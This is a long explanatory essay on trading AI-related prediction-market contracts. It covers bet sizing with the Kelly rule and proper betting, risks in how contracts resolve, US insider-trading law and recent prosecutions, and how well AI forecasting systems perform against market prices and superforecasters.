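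Traders have reason to bet less than the Kelly formula gives because their estimate of *p*, the true chance, is probably too far from the price. They bet where they disagree most with the market, and those are also the cases where they are most likely to be wrong. The usual explanation is that they are unsure of *p*, but that alone doesn't justify making a single bet smaller. If a trader thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the formula gives the same bet as if the chance were known to be 70%, because only the average matters.

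A trader who trusts the market as much as their own forecast should average the 70% forecast and the 55% price, which gives 62.5%. The Kelly fraction is then one sixth, half of what the 70% forecast alone would give. The fraction shrinks in proportion to the weight on the trader's own forecast, so staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction amounts to giving that forecast a quarter of the weight and the price three quarters. Given how few people show lasting skill on Polymarket, a quarter seems generous for someone with no trading record.

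### Ten bets on fast AI progress

Spreading money over ten contracts normally reduces risk. Someone who buys ten unrelated contracts at 55 cents each, each with a 70% chance of paying, loses money overall if five or fewer pay, which happens 15% of the time. Someone who buys only one such contract loses money 30% of the time.

AI contracts are usually related. A trader who expects fast progress might buy Yes on a METR time horizon, a FrontierMath score, a maths milestone and an early model release, all of which depend partly on how quickly the next generation of models improves. Suppose progress over the next six months is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each contract has a 90% chance of paying if it is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow. Each contract then has a 70% chance of paying overall, but the chance that a portfolio of ten loses money is 31%, slightly higher than the 30% for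 a single contract.

Buying more of them makes a loss even more likely. With a hundred such contracts, luck on individual contracts nearly cancels out, so after costs the trader loses money almost every time progress is slow, or about 48% of the time. The average profit per contract is unchanged and the worst losses are smaller than on a single contract, but the trader is mostly making one bet on whether progress will be fast.

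Stakes should reflect how strongly the contracts' outcomes are correlated. A trader who staked Kelly's one third on each of ten contracts would need more than three times the money they have. Staking 10% on each would carry a 30% chance of losing everything if the contracts always paid or failed together. The Kelly fraction would then be one third for all ten combined, or 3.3% each. Real AI contracts fall between independence and perfect correlation, and a trader with only a few dozen past outcomes can't measure how correlated they are.

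A trader can reduce the shared risk by also betting on No. For example, someone who thinks benchmark contracts are underpriced and early-release contracts are overpriced can buy Yes on the first and No on the second. Sudden progress would probably help one bet and hurt the other. But each bet needs to be good on its own, because an overpriced hedge also loses money.

### How a better forecaster can still lose

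Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that whether a forecaster who is more accurate than the market makes money depends on how they bet. They also prove which ways of betting are safe.

One of their examples has three possible outcomes, which could be three companies competing for first place in a ranking.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
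|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecast and the market prices are both very inaccurate, but the forecast has a slightly better Brier score because it is less confident in A. In a race with several outcomes, Kelly's rule divides each dollar according to the forecast, so 64 cents goes on A, 32 on B and 4 on C. That buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts, which pay 72 cents on average, so the better forecaster loses an average of 28 cents per dollar. The rule fails because it assumes the forecast is correct, and so buys a lot of B, which was already priced correctly.

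The safe method, which Gu and colleagues call proper betting, sizes each bet according to a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under a proper scoring rule, people get the best score, on average, by reporting what they really believe. With the Brier score, the number of contracts is proportional to the difference between the forecast and the price. In the example, the forecaster would buy 44 contracts on B for every 32 bet against A and 12 bet against C. The bet against A earns more than the bet against C loses, so the forecaster makes money on average.

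#### Why it works

The proof splits the expected profit from a proper bet into three parts:

expected profit = accuracy gap + disagreement − price impact

The accuracy gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price. The disagreement term measures how far the forecast is from the price, and is never negative. Price impact is the extra cost a trader pays because their own buying moves the price. If the disagreement term is at least as large as the price impact, anyone who is more accurate than the market makes money on average. Gu and colleagues also prove that every strategy with this guarantee is a version of proper betting, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every stake.

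For a yes-or-no contract with forecast *p*, price *q* and true chance *t*, the first two parts are simple enough to write out:

2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = [(*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The left side is the profit from buying 2(*p* − *q*) contracts. With everything multiplied by 1,000, the trader who believes 70% when the price is 55 cents and the true chance is 60% buys 300 contracts and makes an average of $15 before costs. The accuracy gap is −$7.50, because 70% is further from the true 60% than 55% is, and the disagreement term is +$22.50. The trader's forecast is worse than the market's, but the trade is still profitable on average because the trader bought at a price that was too low.

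This means a trader can make money on one contract without forecasting more accurately than the market, as long as they are on the right side of the price by more than the costs. A profit on a few bets therefore doesn't show that someone forecasts better than the market.

Conversely, a better forecaster can lose money on yes-or-no contracts by choosing stakes badly. Suppose ten contracts are all priced at 50 cents. On one, the forecaster says 90% and is exactly right. On the other nine, the forecaster says 55% when the true chance is 45%. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market, because the improvement on the first contract outweighs the slightly worse forecasts on the rest. But buying one of each contract has an expected profit of 40 cents on the first and an expected loss of 5 cents on each of the others, for a total expected loss of 5 cents. If the forecaster instead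 buys in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, with 40 contracts of the first and 5 of each of the others, the expected profit is $13.75.

Someone who knows AI models well may have this kind of record, with one or two insights a year and many weak opinions. They would profit little from the insights if they staked the same amount on every bet.

#### What costs do to the guarantee

If a forecast is closer to the true probability than the market price is, the true probability must lie more than halfway from the price to the forecast. When a contract is priced at 55 cents and trading costs are about 4 cents, a buyer needs a true probability of about 59% to break even. If a trader who is more accurate than the market forecasts 70%, the true probability must be above 62.5%, so buying has an expected profit. If the trader forecasts 60%, the true probability is only certain to be above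 57.5%, so buying may lose money. At these costs, being more accurate than the market guarantees an expected profit only when the forecast differs from the price by at least 8 or 9 points.

The theorem guarantees a positive expected profit, but that profit may be small, and the trader could still run out of money first. It fixes the ratio between bets but not their overall size, so a trader still needs a rule for that, such as a cautious Kelly fraction. In tests on thousands of forecasts by AI models, proper betting was the only strategy that reliably turned accuracy into profit. Gu and colleagues also ran an AI forecaster with real money on Kalshi for a month and called the return very encouraging, but a month is too short to separate skill from luck. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm, though this doesn't affect the proof.

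### How much money is there to win?

A trader with $10,000 who follows the full Kelly fraction would put about $2,700 into the 55-cent contract, which would buy about 4,600 contracts at 57 cents each plus costs. In a small market, there may not be that many for sale at 57 cents.

Suppose the order book has 500 contracts for sale at each cent from 57 upwards. Buying only the first 500 on Kalshi has an expected profit of about $55. Each further 500 cost a cent more per contract, and at 69 cents a contract costs more than it is worth. A trader who buys everything below that price gets 6,000 contracts at an average of 62.5 cents. The expected profit is about $340 on an outlay of $3,850, which is less than 6 cents per contract, although the forecast seemed to be worth 15 cents.

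Forecasting errors also cost more on large orders. If the true chance is 60%, the 500 contracts still make about $5 on average, while the 6,000 lose about $260.

Many AI contracts are small enough for this to matter. Polymarket's contract on a 90% FrontierMath score had drawn about $58,000 in total. A trader who accounted for a tenth of that and earned the 18% from the first example would have made a little over $1,000. Gains were limited even in the 2026 olympiad contract, where No was heavily underpriced at 18 cents. Spending $600 on No at that price, a tenth of all the money traded by then, would have gained about $2,000 on paper.

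AI specialists could trade larger sums only in the monthly best-model contracts. Polymarket's volume in these contracts was $4.2 million in October 2026, which would come to about $50 million over a year. Dubach cites an estimate by Sirolly and colleagues that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate the figures. If the same share applies to AI contracts, about $38 million is left after removing it. The table shows what a trader would earn in a year from different shares of this remaining volume.

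| Share of volume | 2 cents profit per dollar | 5 cents | 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,600 | $18,900 | $37,800 |
| 3% | $22,700 | $56,700 | $113,400 |
| 10% | $75,600 | $189,000 | $378,000 |

Foster McCoy made about 5 cents on each dollar he traded in 2025, so the middle column is what a very good trader might manage. The bottom right corner is close to impossible, because much of the volume comes late in the month, when the favourite costs 95 cents or more and buying it can't make 10 cents per dollar. A trader who made a tenth of all purchases would also drive up the prices they paid.

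The second section estimated that ten hours' work a week, at $100 an hour, would cost $52,000 a year. To cover that, a trader would need about 3% of the volume and McCoy's rate of profit. At the pace of trading in most of November 2026, the same share and rate of profit would bring in only about $32,000 a year. The work would have been well worth doing in December 2025, when Polymarket's volume was $36.3 million and they would have earned about $41,000 in a single month. Someone who already follows frontier models for a living may still find it worth trading as a hobby for a few thousand dollars a year.

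Someone with more money to invest can buy shares instead. A person can put $100,000 into large listed companies that make AI models or chips without noticeably moving the price, and the return doesn't depend on contract wording. But share prices depend much less on the forecast than contract prices do. Suppose a company would be worth 20% more if AI progress is fast than if it is slow, and investors put the chance of fast progress at 55%. If the right figure is 70%, the shares are only about 2.7% too cheap. That is an expected gain of $2,700 on $100,000, more than most AI contracts could offer, but the shares could easily rise or fall by 20% in six months because of interest rates, competition or poor quarterly results. Investors may also already expect fast progress, in which case the share price reflects it and a correct forecast brings no extra profit.

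### Who decides whether the contract pays

All these calculations assume that the contract pays when the event happens. The olympiad contracts showed that it may not, even when everyone agrees about what AI did. In other cases, people disagree about whether the event happened.

In December 2025 Time magazine named "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year and put a group of technology leaders on the cover. A trader who had foreseen that AI would dominate the choice, and who knew which executives mattered most in AI, still had to know how a contract treated a group. A contract on "AI" might not pay, because the title refers to people. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on the cover, and a contract on him might pay if the rules count members of a group, but not if they require an individual winner.

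Traders also have this kind of argument about release dates. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of the year. In November the company quietly let in a small group of testers, and traders argued about whether the platform had gone "live". AI labs often start in the same way, with a preview for selected customers, a waiting list or access for programmers only. A trader who knows that a lab will show its model to fifty companies on the 28th may still not know whether that counts as a release under the contract.

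That doubt belongs in the price. Say a model has a 70% chance of launching by the deadline, but one launch in five would be a limited preview with an even chance of counting:

0.70 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.63

The contract is then worth 63 cents, and the profit on 100 contracts falls from $11.10 to $4.10. A trader who reads the rules closely and finds that previews clearly count can ignore this deduction of 7 cents per contract.

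#### A vote or a ruling

Polymarket put the dispute over its own launch to a blockchain vote. At the time, anyone could propose an outcome by putting up a deposit, and anyone else could challenge it by putting up a deposit too. If the dispute continued, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA voted on the answer. Voters did better financially when they agreed with the majority, so each had a reason to choose the answer they expected others to choose. They could also hold the contract they were voting on.

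Kalshi decides the outcome itself, using the terms and sources it files with its regulator. This avoids relying on voters with money on the result, but Kalshi has its own interests, including keeping its customers and its licence. A trader who disagrees has to persuade Kalshi, its regulator or a court.

The two systems call for slightly different forecasts. On Kalshi, the trader has to predict how the exchange's staff will read the contract. The best-model contracts suggest that staff read the wording literally. In October 2026, every listed model lost even though Google, which made some of them, came first. On Polymarket, the trader has to predict what most voters will think is fair, or what they will expect other voters to think is fair. A trader with a strong literal argument but little public sympathy would probably prefer Kalshi's system.

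A small risk of an unexpected ruling matters most for contracts that seem almost certain to pay. Take a contract that costs 97 cents, on an event that is 99.5% likely. If there is a 3% chance that the exchange or the voters reach the opposite result, the contract pays with probability:

0.995 × 0.97 + 0.005 × 0.03 ≈ 96.5%

Before fees, the buyer loses half a cent on average instead of gaining the 2.5 cents they expected. An AI expert who is right about the event has no advantage here over a trader who has merely read more of the exchange's past rulings.

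## When does technical knowledge become inside information?

How a trader learned a launch date can matter as much as whether the contract counts the launch as a release. A trader can bet on a date they worked out from public clues, but if they read it in their employer's launch plan, the same bet could lose them their job and might lead to criminal charges in the United States.

### What the American rule bans

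The main rule is Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which bans fraud and manipulation in commodity and derivatives trading. The CFTC modelled it on the rule that American authorities use against insider trading in shares. But *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), which adopted and explained the rule, is more lenient than people who know the stock market might expect. Companies that trade derivatives have always known things that others don't. A grain merchant, for example, can trade wheat futures based on how much unsold wheat is in its own silos, without disclosing the amount.

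Material non-public information is the legal term for confidential facts that would matter to a trader. Trading on such facts may break Rule 180.1 if the trader got them through fraud or deception, or breaches an existing duty by using them. The duty can come from a law, an agreement or an informal understanding. Lawyers call it misappropriation when someone trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, usually an employer. The victim is the source, not the person on the other side of the trade.

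A trade can break the rule without moving the price, and attempting to break the rule is also a violation. The trader must have acted intentionally or recklessly, so simple carelessness doesn't count.

In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff reminded prediction market users that they could be liable for trading on inside information. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) notes that the warning also covered people with direct or indirect influence over the event. For example, a manager who can postpone a launch by a day can decide the outcome of a release-date contract.

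None of this restricts people who simply understand AI better than other traders. The earlier estimate for the best-model contract used Arena's published scores and rules, and the one for the time-horizon contract used METR's published figures. Anyone may trade on such estimates without sharing them. A trader who spends $5,000 testing public models may also trade on the unpublished results, because the trader owns them.

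### Five people with an edge

The answers in this table are inferences from the rule and the CFTC's warning, not court rulings. All but the last also assume that AI contracts fall under the rule, which is still disputed.

| Person | What they know | Can they trade on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer | Their company's launch dates and unpublished scores | No |
| Outside tester | Results for an unreleased model, under a confidentiality agreement | No |
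| Benchmark author | Errors in their own test | Unsettled |
| Arena employee | Scores of unreleased models | Probably not |
| Independent researcher | Their own tests of public models | Yes |

Knowing that no launch is coming can also be inside information, and it can be just as valuable as knowing about a launch. In the earlier example, the risk from new models held the price of a contract on the leading model down to 86 cents. Suppose an engineer at the only serious rival knows that its next model has been delayed to the following month. The contract is then worth 96 cents. Although it pays on another company's model, the extra 10 cents come entirely from the confidential schedule of the engineer's employer.

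General know-how is harder to classify. Understanding why reinforcement learning works best on checkable problems is a skill, even if an engineer learned it at work. The result of a recent training run is confidential. An engineer who has seen months of such results may have a vague sense that the company's newest methods are working unusually well, and it is unclear how a court would treat a bet based on that impression.

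An outside tester who signs a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position as the engineer. Without an agreement, the tester's position is less certain. An email from the lab asking the tester to keep the results private might create an understanding, and therefore a duty.

Testers who work for the US government face stricter legal limits. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute behind Rule 180.1, separately bars federal employees and agents from trading on non-public information they obtain through their jobs. It is unclear whether a contractor's staff count as agents, but another provision bars anyone from trading on federal information they have misappropriated.

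A benchmark's author may know how many of the listed answers are wrong. If the author wrote the test independently and never agreed to keep the errors secret, this knowledge looks like the grain merchant's knowledge of its own silos. But the author may work for an organisation that treats the errors as confidential, or have a contract with a lab that paid for the test, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. An author who also decides when to correct the errors, or whether a disputed score counts, can influence the outcome and has a much weaker case for trading.

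Arena's staff can see how unreleased models score before the public does. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to include platform rankings in their definition of confidential information. An Arena employee who bet on a private score would probably breach a duty to Arena, and perhaps one to the lab. Staff who can change how Arena counts votes can also influence the result. One ordinary user's vote barely affects a score, but someone who organised mass voting to win a bet would risk a manipulation charge.

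The independent researcher can rely on their own tests and on public signs of a release, such as a model's name in published code. Tips are riskier because a friend at a lab who mentions a launch date may be breaching a duty, and the researcher may be liable for trading on it. In share trading, courts generally ask whether the person who leaked the information gained something by it, and whether the trader knew. The two main American prosecutions over prediction markets both concern people accused of using information from their own jobs, so neither is likely to settle how the law treats tips.

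### The soldier's case

The first of those prosecutions will help decide whether Rule 180.1 covers AI contracts, although the case doesn't involve AI. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army Special Forces soldier, of betting on the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after helping to plan it. They say he placed 13 bets on Polymarket for about $33,034 and made about $409,881, according to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

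On 26 October 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the charges. She held that the misappropriation doctrine from share trading also applies under the Commodity Exchange Act, because the Act's wording is practically identical to that of securities law. Other judges don't have to follow her ruling, but an AI lab employee could no longer count on the argument that insider-trading law covers only shares.

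Garnett didn't decide whether Van Dyke's contracts were swaps, a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that, for the commodities fraud charge, prosecutors must link the contracts to a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Van Dyke argued that a raid and a president's fall aren't inherently economic events. Prosecutors replied that owners of Venezuelan debt, or companies connected to the country's oil, could have used the contracts to protect themselves against losses. Garnett said the answer depends on facts to be established at trial.

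Contracts on AI launches seem to fit that definition more easily than contracts on Maduro. A strong new model can take customers from a competitor within weeks, so a company that has built its product on the competitor's model might well want to hedge. A contract on whether a model scores 90% on a set of maths problems fits less well, since few businesses gain or lose money from the score itself.

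Some judges define swaps narrowly. In March 2026 a federal judge in Michigan saw "no logical way" to treat Polymarket's sports contracts as swaps (Capriel, 2026, *Polymarket Loses Bid To Block Mich. Gambling Enforcement*). In July a judge in Manhattan declined to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* says the ruling deepened a split among the courts. Those disputes are about whether states can regulate sports betting, but if a higher court defined swaps narrowly in one of them, it could also remove the basis for commodities fraud charges over some AI contracts.

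Van Dyke's trial is due to start on 7 December 2026. His lawyers say he couldn't have known the bets were illegal, because nobody had faced such charges before. Garnett answered that there is always a first time. According to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*, prosecutors expect him to argue that soldiers commonly traded on such information. The judge has said that what other people did is irrelevant unless he can at least show that he knew about it and that someone had told him it was legal. A similar defence would probably do little for a lab employee who said that colleagues were also trading on inside information.

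### The Google engineer's case

In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to the Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Google makes frontier models, but the case concerns search data. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to get early access to the 2025 results of Year in Search, Google's annual list of what people looked up most, and bet on them on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December that year. They say he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. Debevoise says that he bet on 25 outcomes and that the CFTC sued him on the same day as the criminal charges.

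Google and the prosecutors give different accounts of who could see the data. Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all* quotes the criminal complaint, in which prosecutors say that Google let "only a limited number of employees" see it. But CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the tool was open to every employee. The spokesperson still called the bets a serious breach of company policy. Information that thousands of colleagues can see isn't public, so wide access probably isn't a sufficient defense for Spagnuolo. It may, however, weaken the argument that Google carefully guarded something valuable.

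That matters for the wire fraud charge, which requires proof that he misused somebody's property. The Legal 500 describes a 2025 appeal ruling that confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company that owns it. Prosecutors therefore stress that Google gains users and advertising from revealing its list all at once. Commodities fraud doesn't require property, as Sidley's *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026) points out, but it does require a swap. The maximum sentence is 20 years for wire fraud and 10 for commodities fraud.

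Spagnuolo's lawyers challenged both charges in a motion to dismiss on 2 September. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting Wired, reports that they don't flatly deny that he used internal information. They argue that the list had no commercial value to Google and that his bets weren't swaps. If the bets were swaps, they say, any wager on a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match would be one too. They also argue that American courts have no authority over an Italian citizen who lived in Zurich and bet on a site that was closed to Americans. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, expects the question of whether such bets are swaps to reach the Supreme Court.

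A lab engineer who bet on a launch date would find it harder to argue that the information had no commercial value. A rival that learned the date of the next Gemini launch could move its own launch forward by a day and get the press coverage. It is less clear that an unpublished test score has commercial value to a non-profit that plans to give it away.

### Suspicious bets on AI launches

OpenAI has dismissed an employee over prediction market trading. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, again quoting Wired, reports that Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff in early 2026 that the employee had used confidential OpenAI information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. The company hasn't published the employee's name or trades. An employer's finding after an internal investigation is stronger evidence than a suspicious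 chart but weaker than a verdict.

The evidence is much weaker for the December 2025 bets on an early OpenAI release, which Kubinec also described. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, two days before the deadline, and four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information. That is about $3,250 each, very little compared with the job and the civil penalty an OpenAI employee would be risking. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1, the law allowed civil penalties of up to $140,000 or three times the gain for each violation, whichever was greater, and more for manipulation. Insiders may still have made these bets, but someone who had followed the rumours about OpenAI's plans could have made the same trades.

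Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It used factors including each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The most striking cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $24,000 each on average.

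That cluster is hard to explain by luck alone. Still, the flags don't show who owned the accounts or what the owners knew, and one person can own several accounts. New accounts also appear whenever a market is in the news. Another suspicious bet came two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. A new account bet that he would return and made over $16,000. Newspapers were already reporting efforts to bring him back, so the owner could have been an insider or someone following the news.

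Even a good test produces many false alarms when insiders are rare. Imagine 2,000 bets on AI launches from new accounts, of which insiders made 40. Suppose a test flags 80% of the insiders' bets and only 3% of the others:

0.80 × 40 = 32 insiders' bets

0.03 × 1,960 ≈ 59 other bets

Only 35% of the flagged bets would then come from insiders. The real rates are unknown, and the same problem applies to the 1,950 suspected accounts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found across all subjects on Polymarket. Flags like these give an exchange or employer good reason to investigate, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much insiders earn from AI contracts.

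### What employers and exchanges prohibit

OpenAI forbids its staff to use confidential company information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. Google has said that bets like Spagnuolo's would break its policies. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were checking that their old rules on share trading also covered event contracts.

Company rules can go further than the law. The National Law Review lists product-release dates among the kinds of information that could lead to charges, and says a company policy may ban any personal financial transaction in which non-public information from work gives the employee an advantage. Under such a policy, an employer could dismiss someone without proving that a prediction-market contract was a swap or that a launch date was property. For most lab staff, the employment contract is a more immediate limit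 on trading than the law.

The exchanges now say they ban insider trading, though Polymarket used to sound more welcoming of it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the site in 2025 for giving people a financial incentive to reveal information. By May 2026, Polymarket was saying it had flagged Spagnuolo's account itself and worked closely with the authorities. Kalshi has banned users for insider trading, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

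### Do insiders make prices better?

Coplan's earlier remarks reflect a serious argument. If a lab's employee knows on Monday that a model will launch on Thursday, and buys shares in that outcome until the price rises from 40 cents to 90, everyone who looks at the price learns three days early that a launch is likely. That could be useful to a business about to sign a contract with a competing lab. Insiders also need no incentive to do research, because they already know the answer.

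The lab, however, loses control of its secret. In the Van Dyke case, Garnett cited reports that foreign adversaries watch prediction markets for signs of American military plans. A rival lab could likewise watch them for signs of a launch. An employee who has bet on a launch date may also have a reason to speed up or delay the launch.

The gain in accuracy is also limited, because insiders are most useful for dates a few days or weeks away. They know less about what models will be able to do next year, and even OpenAI's researchers didn't foresee their own Millennium proof. Prices for distant events depend on people who study public evidence, and those people need some hope of profit. If insiders regularly take the money in the final week, fewer outsiders will do that research, and prices may become less accurate months ahead even as they improve near the end.

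Semafor's columnist argues that exchanges have reasons both to tolerate insiders and to keep them out. Insiders make the odds more accurate, and television networks won't display odds that keep turning out wrong. But users don't like betting against people who know the answer. Large trading firms such as Citadel Securities, which could make it much easier to buy and sell, are unlikely to join if they think they would be trading against insiders. For that reason, the columnist expects the exchanges to curb insider trading. Their incentive to do so is probably strongest for big contracts on company earnings or interest rates, and weaker for a $58,000 contract on a maths benchmark.

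### The cost to an honest expert

In the earlier example of how market makers protect themselves, one trader in ten knew the result, and the spread had to be at least 10 cents. If one trader in five knows it, the minimum spread doubles to 20 cents. If the midpoint is 50 cents, an expert who correctly values the contract at 58 can buy at 55 with the 10-cent spread and expect to make 3 cents before fees. With the 20-cent spread, the contract costs 60 cents, so the expert can't expect to profit by buying it.

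Insiders also make it harder to tell when a price is wrong. Suppose public evidence gives a model a 40% chance of launching this month, and the contract jumps from 40 cents to 50 with no news. If excited fans cause these jumps, and they happen just as often in months without a launch, the true chance is still 40%. An expert who buys No at 50 cents gets a contract worth 60. But suppose insiders are active, and such a jump happens before 30% of launches and in only 15% of the months without one:

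(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.15) ≈ 57%

No is then worth only 43 cents, so a trade that looked like a gain of 10 cents loses 7 cents on average. The expert read the public evidence correctly but lost because the price reflected information that wasn't public. An expert who can't tell fans from insiders has to skip many of these trades, including some good ones.

If worried users also leave, the expert has fewer uninformed people to trade with. In Kyle's model, halving the uninformed orders halves the profit an expert can make from the same insight. The absence of big trading firms partly offsets this, because those firms would correct many of the pricing errors an expert hopes to find.

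Among AI contracts, those on release dates are the most exposed to inside information, especially in the last week, when many people at a lab know the plan. Traders without inside information have a better chance on a benchmark contract that settles in ten months, because even the labs don't yet know the score. Spotting mistakes about published rules, as Foster McCoy seems to have done in August 2025, requires no secrets.

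Insider-trading rules also weaken the argument that AI practitioners have an advantage because what they learn at work helps them trade. The people who learn the most on the job work at the leading labs, and much of what they learn is confidential. An engineer at an unrelated software company can trade more freely, but mostly knows what any careful reader could find out.

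## Do AI forecasting systems remove the human expert's advantage?

Software can now do much of the reading that a careful outsider would do before trading an AI contract. FutureSearch, the company Dan Schwarz runs, says it costs about 60 cents to research and forecast one Kalshi question. Its system uses ordinary language models such as Claude and Gemini, with instructions and search tools. If systems like this forecast as well as the best people, the price may already reflect a human expert's insight by the time the expert trades.

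### How an AI forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model work on each question separately. Each copy chooses its own searches, reads the results, searches again if it needs to, and gives a probability. The ten answers can differ a lot because one copy may miss an important article or start from a poor estimate of how often similar events happen.

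A supervisor model then identifies where the ten disagree and runs more searches to settle those points. If it labels a new figure high-confidence, the system uses that figure. Otherwise, the system uses the average of the ten.

The last step corrects for language models often giving probabilities too close to 50%. The system multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3, or about 1.73, a correction known as Platt scaling. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, which becomes 1.47, or 81%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. The correction makes the forecast less accurate when the original is on the wrong side of 50%.

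Each step improved the Brier score, where lower is better, on 498 past questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI forecasts with people's. A single copy scored 0.118, the average of ten copies 0.114, the version with a supervisor 0.1125, and the corrected version 0.108. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111, close enough to the corrected version's score that the difference could be chance.

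Market prices were harder to beat.

| Questions | Past or live | AIA Forecaster | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench, price hidden | Past | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| 1,610 from a large prediction market | Past | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| 64 from a large prediction market, price hidden | Live | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The 1,610 questions came from 322 contracts on politics, economics and AI, each with at least 5,000 shares traded and each tested at five dates. The system did worse than the market price, but a mixture of about two-thirds price and one-third AI forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone. So the AI forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

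A trader can use those weights to estimate how much of the gap between the market price and the AI forecast is a real edge. If the price is 50 cents and the system forecasts 80%, the weighted average is 60%, so the edge is about 10 points rather than 30. Costs of around 4 cents, as in the earlier example of a single trade, would still leave an expected profit. But the right weight on the AI forecast could be anywhere from 12% to 47%, and at 12% the edge is only 3.6 cents, which would not cover those costs.

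### How leaks and copied prices inflate scores

Forecasting systems can be tested quickly on past questions, but their searches may turn up the answers. For example, a system asked whether Alphabet's shares will reach $190 by December 2024 may be told to use only articles from before August, yet its search could still return a page that was updated the following January. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with several suspicious results, its score worsened by only 0.55%, so leaks don't seem to explain this system's results.

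A live test avoids the problem because nobody knows the outcome yet. The 64 live contracts in the table are too few to show whether the system or the price was more accurate, but they do show that the system depends heavily on search. Without search, it scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%.

ForecastBench's regular competition is also live, but its scores can be misleadingly high for another reason. Half of its questions come from forecasting sites, and participants see each site's price or crowd forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that simply repeating that figure would score about 71 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the figure and 68.1 with it, both lower than the score for repeating it.

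Dominus compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due. This was a strict test because that price was ten days newer than the one participants saw. 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. The closest were a system from the startup Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median, which were both significantly more accurate before that allowance. Those results deserve some weight because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. But the "prices" include Manifold's play-money prices and Metaculus's crowd forecasts, so beating them doesn't show that either entry could have made money on Kalshi.

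### Have AI systems caught up with the best people?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting sites, which no AI had done before. These results came sooner than the institute's expert panel had expected. In February, the panel's median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, and its median expert predicted 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

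Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed the July result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The objection is sound. The institute says the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

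Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In a Financial Times test on past Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market. In its reasoning for one meeting, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

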